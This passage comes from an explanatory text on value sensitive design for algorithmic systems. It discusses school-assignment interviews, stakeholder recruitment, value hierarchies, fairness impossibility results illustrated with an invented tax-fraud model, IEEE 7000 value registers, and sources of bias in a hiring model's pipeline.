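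| Good schools | Parents judge quality accurately, and unpopular schools can improve in order to compete | Choices that followed reputation and stereotypes, and schools with too little money to attract applicants |
| Community and continuity | Local schools have room for siblings and neighbourhood children | No guaranteed place at a popular local school |

None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. Parents called it "the lottery", and many believed it was mostly random, although chance only broke ties between children with the same priority. Some looked for tricks, and one parent had heard from some families that it was best to list as many schools as possible and from others to list only two. There is a mathematical proof that such tricks do not work, but it did not help people who had never heard of it or did not believe it.

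The application data showed that 96% of children with priority because of where they lived got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. The algorithm is meant to satisfy preferences, and by that standard it served them very well. But they enrolled in schools where an average of 45% of third-graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57% for everyone else. Their neighbourhood schools averaged about 32%, so the priority probably did some good. One parent's story suggests that it did not do more because some families may have ruled out schools they could not reach before choosing, which makes getting a first choice worth less. A counsellor had recommended a school three blocks uphill, but the family had no car and had a kindergartner with special needs.

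Combining methods also corrected an impression that the interviews alone would have left. Parents in the sample valued access to their local school, and some parents in the city were pushing for a return to neighbourhood assignment. But according to the district's figures for 2013–14, 54% of kindergarten applicants had not listed their local school at all.

One of the study's inferences is weaker. Families without the priority listed 11.6 schools on average, and those with it listed 5.5. Robertson and colleagues take this as a possible sign that better-off families used more strategy, but they acknowledge that families who are almost sure of their first choice have little reason to list more. A family with poor odds might also write a long list that reflects its true preferences.

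### Judging a system that does not exist yet

The San Francisco parents and most of the people who spoke about ORES were judging systems they already had experience with. But a team that follows VSD from the start has to ask people about a system that nobody has used and whose learned behaviour the team cannot fully describe.

People can say something useful about an algorithm without understanding it. A Wikipedia editor who knew little about ORES compared it to a BMW, which people can drive without knowing how it works. Parents in San Francisco could have told the school district in 2010 that school tours take up working days and that some families have no car. Robertson and colleagues argue that talking to families early might have exposed the bad assumptions, which seems right for these practical barriers. It is less clear that early interviews would have helped anyone predict the rumours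 about how to beat the lottery, because those came from parents comparing real results.

People find it much harder to predict how they will react to the system's behaviour. One of the diary writers in the prayer study tried a prayer assistant based on ChatGPT out of curiosity. It wrote complete prayers for him, which he disliked because they left him nothing to think through. He preferred a Bible app that asked him questions. His comments helped inspire a concept called Question for Your Prayer, in which an AI would respond to a user's prayer with probing questions.

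Kwon and colleagues then presented this idea and three others as illustrated storyboards to 21 Korean Christians, five of whom had also kept diaries. One participant found the questioning "a bit scary", like an interview with a very analytical person, and expected the answers to feel rigid even if the tone was kind. Another looked forward to telling the AI things that were difficult to tell other people. Both were imagining an AI's behaviour from a few pictures. The researchers say they meant the storyboards to provoke discussion, which they did well, and not to test a product. To find out whether the questions feel like an interrogation, a designer would have to build a system that asks them.

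A different weakness of stories is that participants can take their answers from the text. Participants in the robot workshop started with a story about Tim, a socially anxious doctoral student who practises conversations with a robot. Tim feels safe because the robot does not judge him, gains confidence, and worries that he might behave in a rehearsed way. The workshop's notes then included safety, self-confidence, and the risk of being "less able to act naturally". Poprcova and colleagues report these as values elicited from the participants, but all three were in the story they had just read. The unfinished nanny story is better in this respect because it stops before anyone has used the robot, although its mention of the friends' settings was a deliberate nudge.

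Real excerpts from a system can also mislead participants. Those in the system prompt survey read real instructions but not the conversations those instructions produce. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok produced hate speech, and its developer, xAI, blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt. That week xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated". Many survey participants would probably have found that instruction acceptable.

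There is more evidence for letting people use a working version, though it comes from individual cases, not experiments. The cookie team learned from people who used its modified browser how tiring constant consent requests are. Use of a working version also revealed the missing button in Huggle and the diary writer's objection to finished prayers. Fictions and storyboards have produced rich discussion and some unexpected values. But none of the studies covered here compared a story with a prototype using comparable groups, or checked whether the values people expressed about a story matched their reactions to the finished system. Stories are still worth using early on, when there is nothing to try and the team could decide to build something else.

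Prototypes used to be expensive, which was a good reason to rely on stories. For many products, a team can now write instructions for a general-purpose model and have a rough version the same day. The hiring team could run its screen on old applications, then show people who have applied for similar jobs some real rejections and the reasons the system generated for them.

However, a small set of real outputs will mostly show ordinary behaviour. If the screen makes a serious mistake in one of every 200 applications, a person who looks at 20 random results has about a 10% chance of seeing one. The team would have to search for mistakes to include and tell participants how rare they are. It would also need to repeat the exercise if the supplier replaced the underlying model, because participants would have judged a system that no longer exists.

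### Who takes part and whose answers count

All of these studies relied on people who were easy to reach. The San Francisco researchers recruited parents through four online parenting groups. Twelve of the 13 gave details about themselves, and all twelve came from households where a parent had a university degree. Only one described their income as low, and none was Black, although reducing racial isolation was the district's first goal. The researchers also used a presentation by the district's African American Parent Advisory Council, but they concede that they cannot fully explain why underserved families chose the schools they did.

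Interview studies often stop recruiting at "saturation", the point at which new interviews add no new themes. This can make the findings seem more complete than they are, because saturation applies only to the kind of people interviewed. Robertson and colleagues reached it after about ten interviews, so more parents of the same kind would probably have added little, but a Spanish-speaking parent with two jobs might still have raised a new theme.

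Small samples can also miss the 7–10% of strong objectors who are enough to rule out an option under value dams and flows. If 10% of a population objects to a feature, a random sample of eight people has a 43% chance of including no objectors, and a sample of 16 has a 19% chance. With 109 people the chance is practically zero, but researchers usually cannot ask each person in a survey of that size why they object. A sensible approach would be to use interviews first to find possible objections, then a survey to see how many people share them. Even a large survey needs to include the right people, though. In the system prompt study, 44% of participants used AI at least daily, and they may be more comfortable with it than people who are affected by a chatbot but don't use it.

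Some studies leave out the intended users altogether. The eight people in the robot workshop were mainly academic researchers who develop or study technology for mental health. Poprcova and colleagues plan to involve people with social anxiety in a later study, so the values they have found so far are experts' ideas about what such people need. Experts know about risks that patients may not, such as a treatment that brings early relief but teaches no lasting skills. But shame was among the risks the workshop ranked lowest, and people who fear being judged might well have ranked it higher.

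After recruiting participants, researchers still have to decide how much weight to give each answer. The prayer study's most popular concept was Daily Thankful, an AI that would search a person's messages, posts and photos for things to be grateful for. Fourteen of the 21 participants said they would use it. Kwon and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a leading example of AI taking over too much, because finding reasons for gratitude is part of the prayer. They quote two participants who found the idea uncomfortable or overwhelming, both among the seven who would not use it. They defend this by arguing that a majority's preference does not invalidate a different experience. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand what could go wrong with such a product, but a company deciding whether to offer it as an option would have to give more weight to the fourteen who would use it.

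Rules about who may give feedback can exclude people, just as recruitment can. The editor who made the BMW comparison wanted people to be able to correct ORES's mistakes, but only if they had enough trusted edits. Smith and colleagues accordingly recommended that trusted users be able to give feedback on the algorithm. Limiting feedback to these users would protect the system from vandals, but it would also shut out newcomers who know about ORES's errors first-hand because it wrongly flagged their good edits.

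Some people think the system should not be built at all. In St Paul, Minnesota, the county, the city and the public schools agreed to combine data on students to predict which children were at risk of becoming delinquent, without first consulting residents. Residents feared bias against children of colour, and their protests ended the plan. An interview that asks only how a system should work gives people no chance to reject it. Kwon and colleagues gave participants that chance by asking whether they would use each of four concepts at all, and they argue that leaving AI out can be a legitimate design choice. All 21 participants, however, were willing to use at least one of the concepts.

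## Turning values into requirements that can be tested

Conceptual work and interviews give a team working definitions and some evidence about what people want, but an engineer still cannot test a hiring screen for "courtesy". Someone has to turn the value into a requirement, a statement about the system that a test can show to be true or false, such as "every applicant receives a decision within ten days". VSD has no concrete procedure for this step, as *Building a "-Sensitive Design" Methodology from Political Philosophies or Ideologies* (2026) points out. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026) cites a systematic review that found only two studies of how to turn abstract values into concrete requirements.

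### The value hierarchy

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the value hierarchy in 2013 to fill this gap. It is a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm states what promoting or respecting the value involves in a particular setting. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) includes one of his examples, housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The resulting requirements are at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area, which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

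A team can also build the hierarchy from the bottom up by asking "for the sake of what?" about each requirement. This works well for a design that already exists. In the hiring screen, recruiters read only the top 200 applications for the sake of saving time, and they save time for the sake of filling jobs faster. If no requirement leads up to courtesy, the team has named it as a value but done nothing about it.

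In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) list four ways a lower item can be "for the sake of" a higher one: it may be a means to it, be a goal that contributes to it, be a condition that makes it possible, or remove an obstacle to it. They want stakeholders to spell out which relation applies in each case. For example, anyone who calls a consent form a means to privacy has to explain how it protects people.

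None of the steps down is a deduction. Two people can agree that privacy matters and disagree about every norm beneath it, often because they understand the value differently. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, therefore separates conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which works out what it requires in one setting. He shows the difference with a health app:

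- If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously where it can, and delete it after a time.
- If privacy means control, the app needs a database that records each user's choices about sharing, and an interface for changing them.
- If privacy means that data should flow only where the setting makes it appropriate (to a doctor but not an employer, for instance), the designers must first establish those norms and then build them into the app.

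A diagram with three levels doesn't show this choice of how to define a value, so the Delft institute's article proposes a fourth level. The choice can determine whether a product is possible. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* discusses a car that drives around the city looking for parking offences. The owners of parked cars can hardly give informed consent as it passes, so a definition of privacy that requires consent could rule the car out. But if privacy means collecting as little data as possible, the operator could come close by immediately deleting the number plates of correctly parked cars.

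Stakeholders who disagree can each draw a hierarchy and compare them to see whether they differ over the meaning of a value, a norm or a requirement. Sometimes they hold different values but agree on a requirement. For example, an applicant who wants courtesy and another who wants fairness may both ask for a named person to answer questions about rejections. Van de Poel calls this an "overlapping consensus", a term from the philosopher John Rawls.

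### From preventing harm to an app's settings

Umbrello and van de Poel also applied the hierarchy to Corona Datenspende, the German health-data app. This analysis too came after the app's release, so it did not influence the design.

They started with preventing harm because it is one of the more abstract values. For norms, they took two of the seven principles for socially beneficial AI that Luciano Floridi and colleagues had published: privacy protection with the consent of the people whose data the system uses, and "situational fairness", which requires designers to keep biases in the data from spreading into decisions. The privacy norm leads to technical choices such as replacing names with pseudonyms, storing data on the user's own phone, and deleting it automatically after a set period. The fairness norm leads to removing variables and proxies that are irrelevant to the outcome.

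These requirements are easy to test, but some of them don't fully capture the norms. The health institute labelled donors' data with pseudonyms, but Umbrello and van de Poel note that someone might still re-identify the donors. The app recorded age, height, weight, gender and postcode, a combination few people share. A requirement to limit the risk of re-identification would be closer to the norm than a requirement to use pseudonyms. Storing data on the phone suits a contact-tracing app better than one meant to send data to researchers. Removing irrelevant variables would leave the postcode in place because the institute needed it to map the disease, even though it could also help someone discriminate against a district.

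Other harms, such as the false sense of security that the Dutch experts feared, depend on people's behaviour, which no software setting controls. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend looking for such effects in progressively larger trials, as with a new drug. They think the institute may have been unwise to release the app without such trials, which it did because of the emergency.

### Benefits to maximise and limits to keep

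For Umbrello and van de Poel, a value that the product promotes, such as public health, becomes a criterion that the design should satisfy as far as possible. A value that it must respect, such as fairness, becomes a constraint. They put this in words, but a formula of the kind engineers use for optimisation makes the structure clearer:

maximise B(d), subject to Hᵢ(d) ≤ Lᵢ for every respected value i

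Here d is a possible design, B is its benefit, Hᵢ is its harm to the respected value i, and Lᵢ is the most harm to that value that the team will allow. For Corona Datenspende, B might be how early the map shows an outbreak, and one Hᵢ might be the probability that an outsider can identify a donor.

If designers instead added up the benefits and subtracted the harms, they could approve an app that exposed a few thousand people's health records, provided that it warned enough other people in time. With constraints, no amount of benefit can justify violating one. Umbrello and van de Poel also worry about companies that advertise a good cause to excuse a product that violates basic principles, and the constraints rule this out. But constraints alone are not enough, because an app that does nothing would satisfy all of them.

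The formula does not set the limits, so someone has to decide how much re-identification risk is tolerable. Often, no design could meet a limit of zero. When no design meets every limit, van de Poel suggests looking for another adequate norm under one of the values, or inventing a new design that avoids the conflict. The first approach needs scrutiny because a team with a deadline may choose whichever norm its product already meets.

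### One tax model and three definitions of fairness

An invented case shows how much can depend on the choice of norm. A tax office uses a model to screen 10,000 declarations for fraud. Group A filed 8,000, of which 400 are fraudulent, and group B filed 2,000, of which 200 are fraudulent. In each group, the model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest filers. It therefore flags 320 frauds and 380 honest people in group A, and 160 frauds and 90 honest people in group B.

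| Working definition of fairness | Group A | Group B | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates: the same share of honest filers flagged and of frauds missed | 5% and 20% | 5% and 20% | Yes |
| Equal precision: the same share of flags that are correct | 46% | 64% | No |
| Equal flag rates: the same share of all declarations flagged | 8.75% | 12.5% | No |

Members of both groups could call this model unfair. In group A, more than half of the people the office inspects have done nothing wrong, compared with 36% in group B. People in group B are more likely to be inspected. The office could reply that an honest filer has the same 5% chance of being inspected in either group. All of these statements are true, so the office has to choose a working definition of fairness before an engineer can say whether the model meets the requirement.

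More careful engineering would not remove the conflict. Suppose the office improved the model for group A until 64% of its flags were correct there too, while still catching 80% of the fraud. To do this, it would have to cut wrong flags in group A from 380 to 180, or 2.4% of the group's honest filers. Precision would be equal across the two groups, but an honest person in group B would be more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A.

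Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of honest filers whom the model flags. The base rate p is the share of the group's declarations that are fraudulent. PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision, and FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of frauds the model misses. The first factor, p/(1 − p), is 1/19 for group A and 1/9 for group B. If precision and the share of missed frauds are the same in both groups, the false-positive rate in group B must be 19/9, or about 2.1, times that in group A.

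A model with equal precision in two groups cannot also have equal false-positive and false-negative rates if the base rates differ. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) proves this using only Bayes' theorem, starting from equal error rates and deriving unequal precision, as in the tax example. The proof requires the model to make some false alarms. A model that missed a fifth of the frauds in each group but never flagged an honest person would have 100% precision in both. Writers often give a perfect predictor as the exception, but that is stricter than necessary for yes-or-no flags.

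Equal flag rates conflict with equal error rates when fraud is more common in one group. If the model catches 80% of frauds and flags 5% of honest people in every group, it will flag a larger share of the group with more fraud. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of equal flag rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible. Calibration, the counterpart of equal precision for a model that gives scores, requires for example that about 30% of declarations with a score of 30% are fraudulent in each group.

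*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves the corresponding result for scores. In the tax office example, its three conditions are calibration, the same average score for honest people in both groups, and the same average score for fraudsters in both groups. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. The proof applies to scores from any source, so replacing the model with experienced officials would not help.

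This explains much of the dispute over COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, any tool with the same precision and false-negative rate for both groups would wrongly flag black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not. No adjustment to COMPAS could therefore have satisfied both the journalists and the tool's maker.

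### How far the theorem binds a project

Bell and Bynum (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the conflict is milder in practice. If a team accepts a small margin of error between groups, many models can satisfy all three of Chouldechova's measures even when base rates differ moderately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that near-equality on all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so the disagreement is partly about how small the margin has to be. In the improved tax model, the two false-positive rates are 2.4% and 5%. An office that tolerated a gap of three percentage points would count these as equal, but honest people in group B might not, since they are about twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. When errors are rare, a requirement should probably limit the ratio between the two rates as well as the gap.

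The theorem also treats base rates as fixed, although people may change their behaviour in response to a model. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that when they do, error rates and precision can both be equal across groups. But if one group generally finds it harder to comply, this is possible only if the groups face different stakes. For the tax office, that could mean larger penalties for fraud in one group, which many people would consider more unfair than the original disparity.

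In a real office, the base rates of 5% and 10% would be uncertain because they would come from past inspections. If officials had inspected group B twice as often, they would have confirmed about twice as much fraud per declaration there even if both groups were equally honest. The office should check whether inspection rates differed before it accepts that a difference in base rates limits its options.

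The choice of measure should depend on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false-negative rates for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone. A tax inspection falls between these because it is a second look that can mean days of work for an honest person.

What the office can measure also limits the choice. It learns the model's precision from inspections it already carries out, and it can estimate the false-positive rate closely because nearly all filers are honest. Missed frauds are much harder to count. In the original example, there are 120 among the 9,050 declarations the model did not flag. A random sample of 500 of these declarations would contain about seven frauds, far too few to compare two groups. A requirement for equal false-negative rates therefore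 commits the office to thousands of extra inspections, mostly of honest people.

### A record from value to requirement

Once a team has settled on a definition, it needs a record of its reasons, especially if other people take over the system. IEEE 7000, a voluntary standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, provides a way to keep that record. Its international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), covers concept exploration and development for all kinds of products, including AI. It sets out five processes: exploring the context, eliciting and ranking values, defining ethical requirements, designing against risks, and managing transparency.

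Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how these fit together. The team keeps a Value Register, in which numbered entries link each core value to the software. A core value has several "value qualities", the forms it takes in this product. Each quality leads to an ethical value requirement, preferably with a threshold that a tester can check. The team then asks what could prevent the system from meeting the requirement, and adds a control against each threat. An entry for the tax office could look like this:

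| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 Core value | Fairness |
| 1.1 Value quality | Honest filers carry the same burden in every group |
| 1.1.1 Ethical value requirement | The model flags honest filers in groups A and B at rates that differ by at most one percentage point |
| 1.1.1.1 Threat | Retraining on past inspections pushes the rate up in one group |
| 1.1.1.1.1 Control | The office compares the rates before each release and keeps the old model if the gap is too wide |

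For a high-risk system, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and records the risk that remains with the controls in place. Someone who finds an odd line in the release procedure years later can use the numbers to trace it back to the value it serves.

Some requirements concern the organisation rather than the software. Spiekermann and Winkler describe an app that tracked older customers' locations inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list of values beforehand named privacy as the main ethical issue, but those who visited the shop and talked to customers found that helpfulness mattered more to the customers. The app could offer a large green button for calling an assistant, but it would work only if the shop employed enough assistants, so the staffing level becomes a requirement too.

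Under the standard, managers and stakeholder representatives rank core values rather than trading them off against one another. The criteria for ranking include existing law and ethical guidelines, which could move privacy back above helpfulness in the shop. Ranking does not help the tax office, though, because equal error rates and equal precision both belong under fairness. The office could put fairness first and still not know which requirement to write.

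Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and she and Winkler present traceability as its main advance over VSD. Traceability does improve accountability, but the numbers in the register show only that somebody linked a requirement to a value, not whether the link is sound. The standard also expects a company's partners to give access to their systems, and a team that builds on another firm's general-purpose model may not get that access.

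The same chain can help a team examine a finished product. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applies value-based engineering to conversations with a career-counselling chatbot and identifies characteristics of the system that undermined users' values.

### Metrics and other kinds of evidence

IEEE 7000 leaves each team to find its own thresholds and tests. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) gives more guidance on what to look for. It draws on documents about AI ethics and breaks each value into criteria, which serve as questions for an assessor. It then links the criteria to three kinds of evidence, which it calls manifestations. Quantifiable indicators are measurements, such as a false-positive rate. Process-oriented practices are things the developers do, such as obscuring personal data.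 Signifiers are documents explaining how people can use or challenge the system.

Privacy has six criteria in this framework: consent, data protection, control over processing, and the rights to correct, erase and see one's data. The evidence for them is non-numerical and includes a written declaration of consent, a statement of how long the company keeps the data, and a form for complaints. Fairness has eight definitions, all based on statistical measures. Yurrita and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds for these because an acceptable error rate depends on the application. They add that a system with equal error rates could still be unfair if the rates were too high for everyone.

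Yurrita and colleagues also arrange the values in a circle, with those likely to conflict on opposite sides. Privacy, security and performance are opposite transparency and explainability. Fairness, non-discrimination and the public interest are opposite values that strengthen the individual, such as being able to contest a decision. In their imagined example, a team builds a model that accepts or refuses applications for life insurance. The team wants to explain refusals, but some explanation methods compare the applicant with similar people in the training data, so those people's medical records would become part of the explanation. The team could use the circle to spot this conflict early, and Yurrita and colleagues want a wide range of stakeholders to negotiate how to resolve it. However, the arrangement is their judgement about typical conflicts, and a project may have others. The clash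 within fairness does not appear on the circle, because fairness has only one place on it.

### Starting from human rights

Aizenberg and van den Hoven fix the top of the hierarchy in advance. They take their values from the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and put human dignity at the root. Freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life come next, each for the sake of dignity. Below these are values more familiar from AI ethics, such as privacy, transparency, safety and non-discrimination. Stakeholders then work out the norms and requirements for each product. In one of the paper's examples, privacy requires informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Consent is then implemented as an opt-in, and confidentiality as a form of encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

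Under Aizenberg and van den Hoven's approach, as under Umbrello and van de Poel's minimum conditions, the applicants win the dispute over recruits who "fit in". Stakeholders have less freedom than in ordinary VSD, but they can still ask for more than the law requires, because Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat the rights as moral values and not as a summary of court rulings.

They acknowledge that the approach has limits. Other societies may choose other values. Rights also conflict, as free expression does with protection from hate speech, and the hierarchy does not determine which should take priority. Their paper offers a plan but no completed case, and it does not specify who selects the stakeholders or who decides when the team has consulted them enough.

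If no available design meets an important requirement, the team can trace that requirement back to the right the product would violate. Aizenberg and van den Hoven conclude that the team should then look for a new solution or acknowledge that AI would do harm in that setting. They compare this with how engineers keep cars and bridges out of service if they fail certification.

### What a number leaves out

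Dignity shows most clearly what can be lost when a value is turned into testable requirements. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a robot that lifts hospital patients out of bed. Engineers can specify the angle and speed of a safe lift. When a nurse lifts a patient, the two also get to know each other, which can make the patient more honest about symptoms and more willing to take medicine. A robot could pass every test of angle and speed while removing that contact. Aizenberg and van den Hoven call this kind of mistake the "formalism trap", a term from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, who argue that mathematics cannot capture the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. Chouldechova, whose own work is statistical, likewise calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

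A team can also meet a numerical target while defeating its purpose. If the tax office adopts equal flag rates, it can comply by inspecting another 300 people from group A at random, which brings both groups to 12.5%. About 297 of the 300 would be honest. Nobody in group B would be better off, yet the report to management would show that the system had become fair. This is more likely in a learned system if developers put the measure into its training objective, because training favors whatever raises the score.

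A precise requirement can also make people stop questioning the product itself. In van de Poel's hen example, a battery cage with 450 cm² per hen meets the requirement, and its owner can advertise that it does. When he presented the example, someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. He agreed that the question was morally important but said his method did not cover it.

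Defenders of the hierarchy can reply that Van de Poel never claimed a requirement is equivalent to its value. Asking "for the sake of what?" is meant to bring people back to the value when the requirement no longer serves it. The Delft institute's article adds that explicit choices let stakeholders hold designers to account. A taxpayer can dispute a 5% limit on wrong flags, but can do little with a promise to be fair. Not every requirement has to be a number, either. A hospital could require that a nurse be present whenever the robot lifts a patient, and an inspector could check that without measuring dignity.

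These replies are convincing as long as somebody has the time and authority to go back up the hierarchy. In the hospital, a manager who needs to save money may notice that the robot passes its tests with or without the nurse there. Some values may have no adequate requirement. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) accepts that designers may be unable to translate every value into a design characteristic. A team can still enter such a value in its register, leave the threshold blank, and name a person who will judge the system against that value and can stop the release.

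## The technical investigation of a learned system

Engineers can test a system against a numerical requirement, but they can rarely tell from a failed test what caused the problem. To find the cause, they need a technical investigation, where the team either examines an existing system, as the cookie team did with old browsers, or builds a new one to support its chosen values.

Examining and building are harder to separate when a system learns. A team building a new model usually starts with data, labels or a whole model that somebody made for another purpose, so it has something to examine before it has built anything. Some systems never had an initial design stage at which anyone could have built values in. For example, Delft Design for Values (2024) discusses algorithms that grew out of simpler record-keeping systems and that track patients' drug use, drawing on facts such as a criminal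 record or a past sexual assault. Anyone who wants to improve such a system has to begin by examining what is already there.

### Value decisions along the pipeline

In the retailer's hiring screen, somebody makes a value decision at each of eight stages, often without noticing. An engineer can also run a check at each stage.

| Stage | A value decision | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Predict whom recruiters would pick, or who would do the job well | Train a model on each target and see who is in only one of the two top 200s |
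| Data | Which past applicants to include | Count each group and compare the model's errors across groups |
| Labels | What the labellers may see while they judge a CV | Have people label the same CVs with and without names |
| Features | Whether a gap in employment counts | Retrain without it and see who moves up or down |
| Objective | Whether errors in small groups get extra weight | Retrain with several weightings and compare errors by group |
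| Threshold | How many applications recruiters will read | Recount the errors at several cut-offs |
| Explanation | Whether the reasons are for recruiters or applicants | Change the fact that the explanation cites and see if the score moves |
| Interface | Whether recruiters see the score before the CV | Vary this at random and compare recruiters' decisions |

The data stage involves more than technical decisions, because engineers who agree that data should be balanced can mean quite different things by it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave machine-learning engineers an unfamiliar set of face photographs for a system that would recognise thieves in jewellery shops. Four wanted the photographs to reflect the shop's customers or location, and four wanted equal numbers from every group. Two of these eight also mentioned matching the American population,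 and a ninth engineer named the population of criminals. Two engineers mentioned a different aim, similar accuracy for every group. As remedies, eight would have collected more data, two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, and one suggested deleting the images on which the system performed badly. Deleting those images would improve the test results without helping anyone who looked like the people in them.

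Labels reflect the judgement of the people who write them, and a team can influence that judgement by deciding what the labellers see. ORES, the system that scores Wikipedia edits for likely damage, was trained partly on edits that volunteers had labelled. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) explains that the labelling page hid signs of who made each edit, which should have helped volunteers judge the edit rather than the editor. But the training data also included edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were harmless. This saved a lot of labelling, but it may have led the model to associate experience with quality. Volunteers could check the assumption by labelling a few hundred of those edits.

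The training objective matters most to small groups. If 5% of applicants belong to a group and the model is ten percentage points less accurate for them, its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. Training that maximises overall accuracy will therefore do little to correct the disparity.

When the team sets a model's threshold, it decides which errors are worse. One of Boyd's engineers worried that a false alarm could bring the police to an innocent shopper, and said that "people's lives are potentially on the line". Another would have accepted more false alarms because a missed thief would cost the shop more. Any threshold implies a ratio between the two harms, which the team can calculate if the model's scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose recruiters stop after 200 applications, and the last applicant they read about has a 40% chance of being suitable. The expected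 harm of rejecting this person is 0.4 times the harm of losing a suitable applicant, and the expected harm of reading on is 0.6 times the harm of wasting a recruiter's time. By stopping there, the company treats these as equal, so it acts as if losing a suitable applicant were only 1.5 times as bad as reading one unsuitable application. Many applicants would probably object to that ratio, and the team can ask them whether they do.

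### Bias that nobody put there

Umbrello and van de Poel argue that a model may still be biased after a team has withheld ethnicity and proxies for it, such as the postcode, and corrected training data that represents some groups badly. This bias may be emergent, meaning that nobody intended or foresaw it and it resulted from the way the model learned. It may also be opaque, so that a person who inspects the network may not be able to see it. Friedman and Nissenbaum used "emergent bias" differently, for bias that appears after release because the users or society have changed.

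Facts that each reveal little about an applicant's sex can reveal much more in combination. Suppose the hiring screen uses 25 yes-or-no facts from each CV, and each fact alone would let someone guess an applicant's sex correctly 60% of the time. Few people would call any of these facts a proxy. But if they are independent of one another within each sex, guessing by the majority of the 25 would be right about 85% of the time. A model that learned from the decisions of recruiters who preferred men could use this combination without anyone having chosen it. Removing the two or three most suspicious facts would hardly help, and removing all 25 would leave little to judge applicants by.

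One engineer told Boyd about a similar problem with X-rays. The images came from two places, one with a much higher rate of disease, and the model learned to tell the places apart rather than detect the disease. It first used differences such as image resolution and, after the developers removed these, the shape of the patients' identification tags. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates why removing proxies one at a time can take so long.

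In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel argues that systems that learn are also harder to control than older technologies. He and Umbrello think a team should release them in stages and sometimes avoid certain machine-learning techniques altogether. A simpler model with readable rules would be less opaque, though it could still learn a prejudice from biased labels.

### What testing can and cannot show

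An engineer who can't find a biased rule inside a network can still test for bias by feeding it applications from men and women and comparing the results. For this test, the company needs to know applicants' sex even if the model doesn't use it. The engineer can also change one fact in a CV, such as the name, and see whether the score changes. A changed score shows that the model is responding to that fact, but if the score stays the same, the model may still be responding to other facts in the CV.

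Testing is much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. A system that makes a serious mistake in one of every 100 cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests without one, yet it would make about 20 serious mistakes across 2,000 applicants. Comparing groups requires even more data. If the team divides those applicants by two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and whether they have a disability, it has 80 groups averaging 25 people each. The team would have to decide in advance which comparisons matter most, and could miss a bias against a group it had not thought of.

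A test can also mislead if the answers it treats as correct are flawed. If the retailer measures accuracy against recruiters' past decisions, a model that copies the recruiters' prejudices will score very well. Having other people judge a sample of old applications would help, provided they don't share those prejudices.

Even a perfect test of the model would not show how recruiters use its scores. Recruiters might ignore the scores, or trust them only when they confirm a first impression. A team therefore has to test the recruiters and the software together.

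### Intended, embodied and realised values

Van de Poel distinguishes intended, embodied and realised values to describe how a value can get lost between design and use. Intended values are those the designers aim at. An artefact embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and, because of this, using it properly promotes or respects the value. Realised values are those that result from use. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to prevent flooding and it does so. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, even if its designers intended it to.

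The distinction helps a team decide what to repair. If the hiring screen ranks applicants fairly but recruiters skip everyone with a foreign name, fairness is embodied in the screen but not realised in practice, so the company should change how recruiters work. If the ranking itself is unfair, engineers have to change the model, because better training for recruiters will not be enough. If the screen causes a harm that nobody considered, the team may need to add to its list of intended values.

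Emergent bias is a problem for this account. Because embodiment requires intention, a recommendation system that traps people in a narrow range of opinions does not embody disrespect for truth unless somebody designed it to. Some philosophers would drop the requirement, but Van de Poel keeps it because otherwise a bread knife would embody killing, since people can use it to kill. He says that once a harm occurs systematically, designers acquire a duty to design against it. For a VSD team, this has much the same practical result as dropping the requirement, as long as somebody is looking for the harm.

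### A biased model and fairer decisions on Wikipedia

On Wikipedia, researchers can see both a model's scores and what people did with them. The RCFilters feature flags recent edits by colour according to their ORES score. Yellow means an edit may be damaging, orange means it is likely damaging, and red means it is very likely damaging. The volunteers who check edits can also see whether the editor has an account. They tend to look more closely at people without one, which the philosopher Paul de Laat has argued is unfair profiling.

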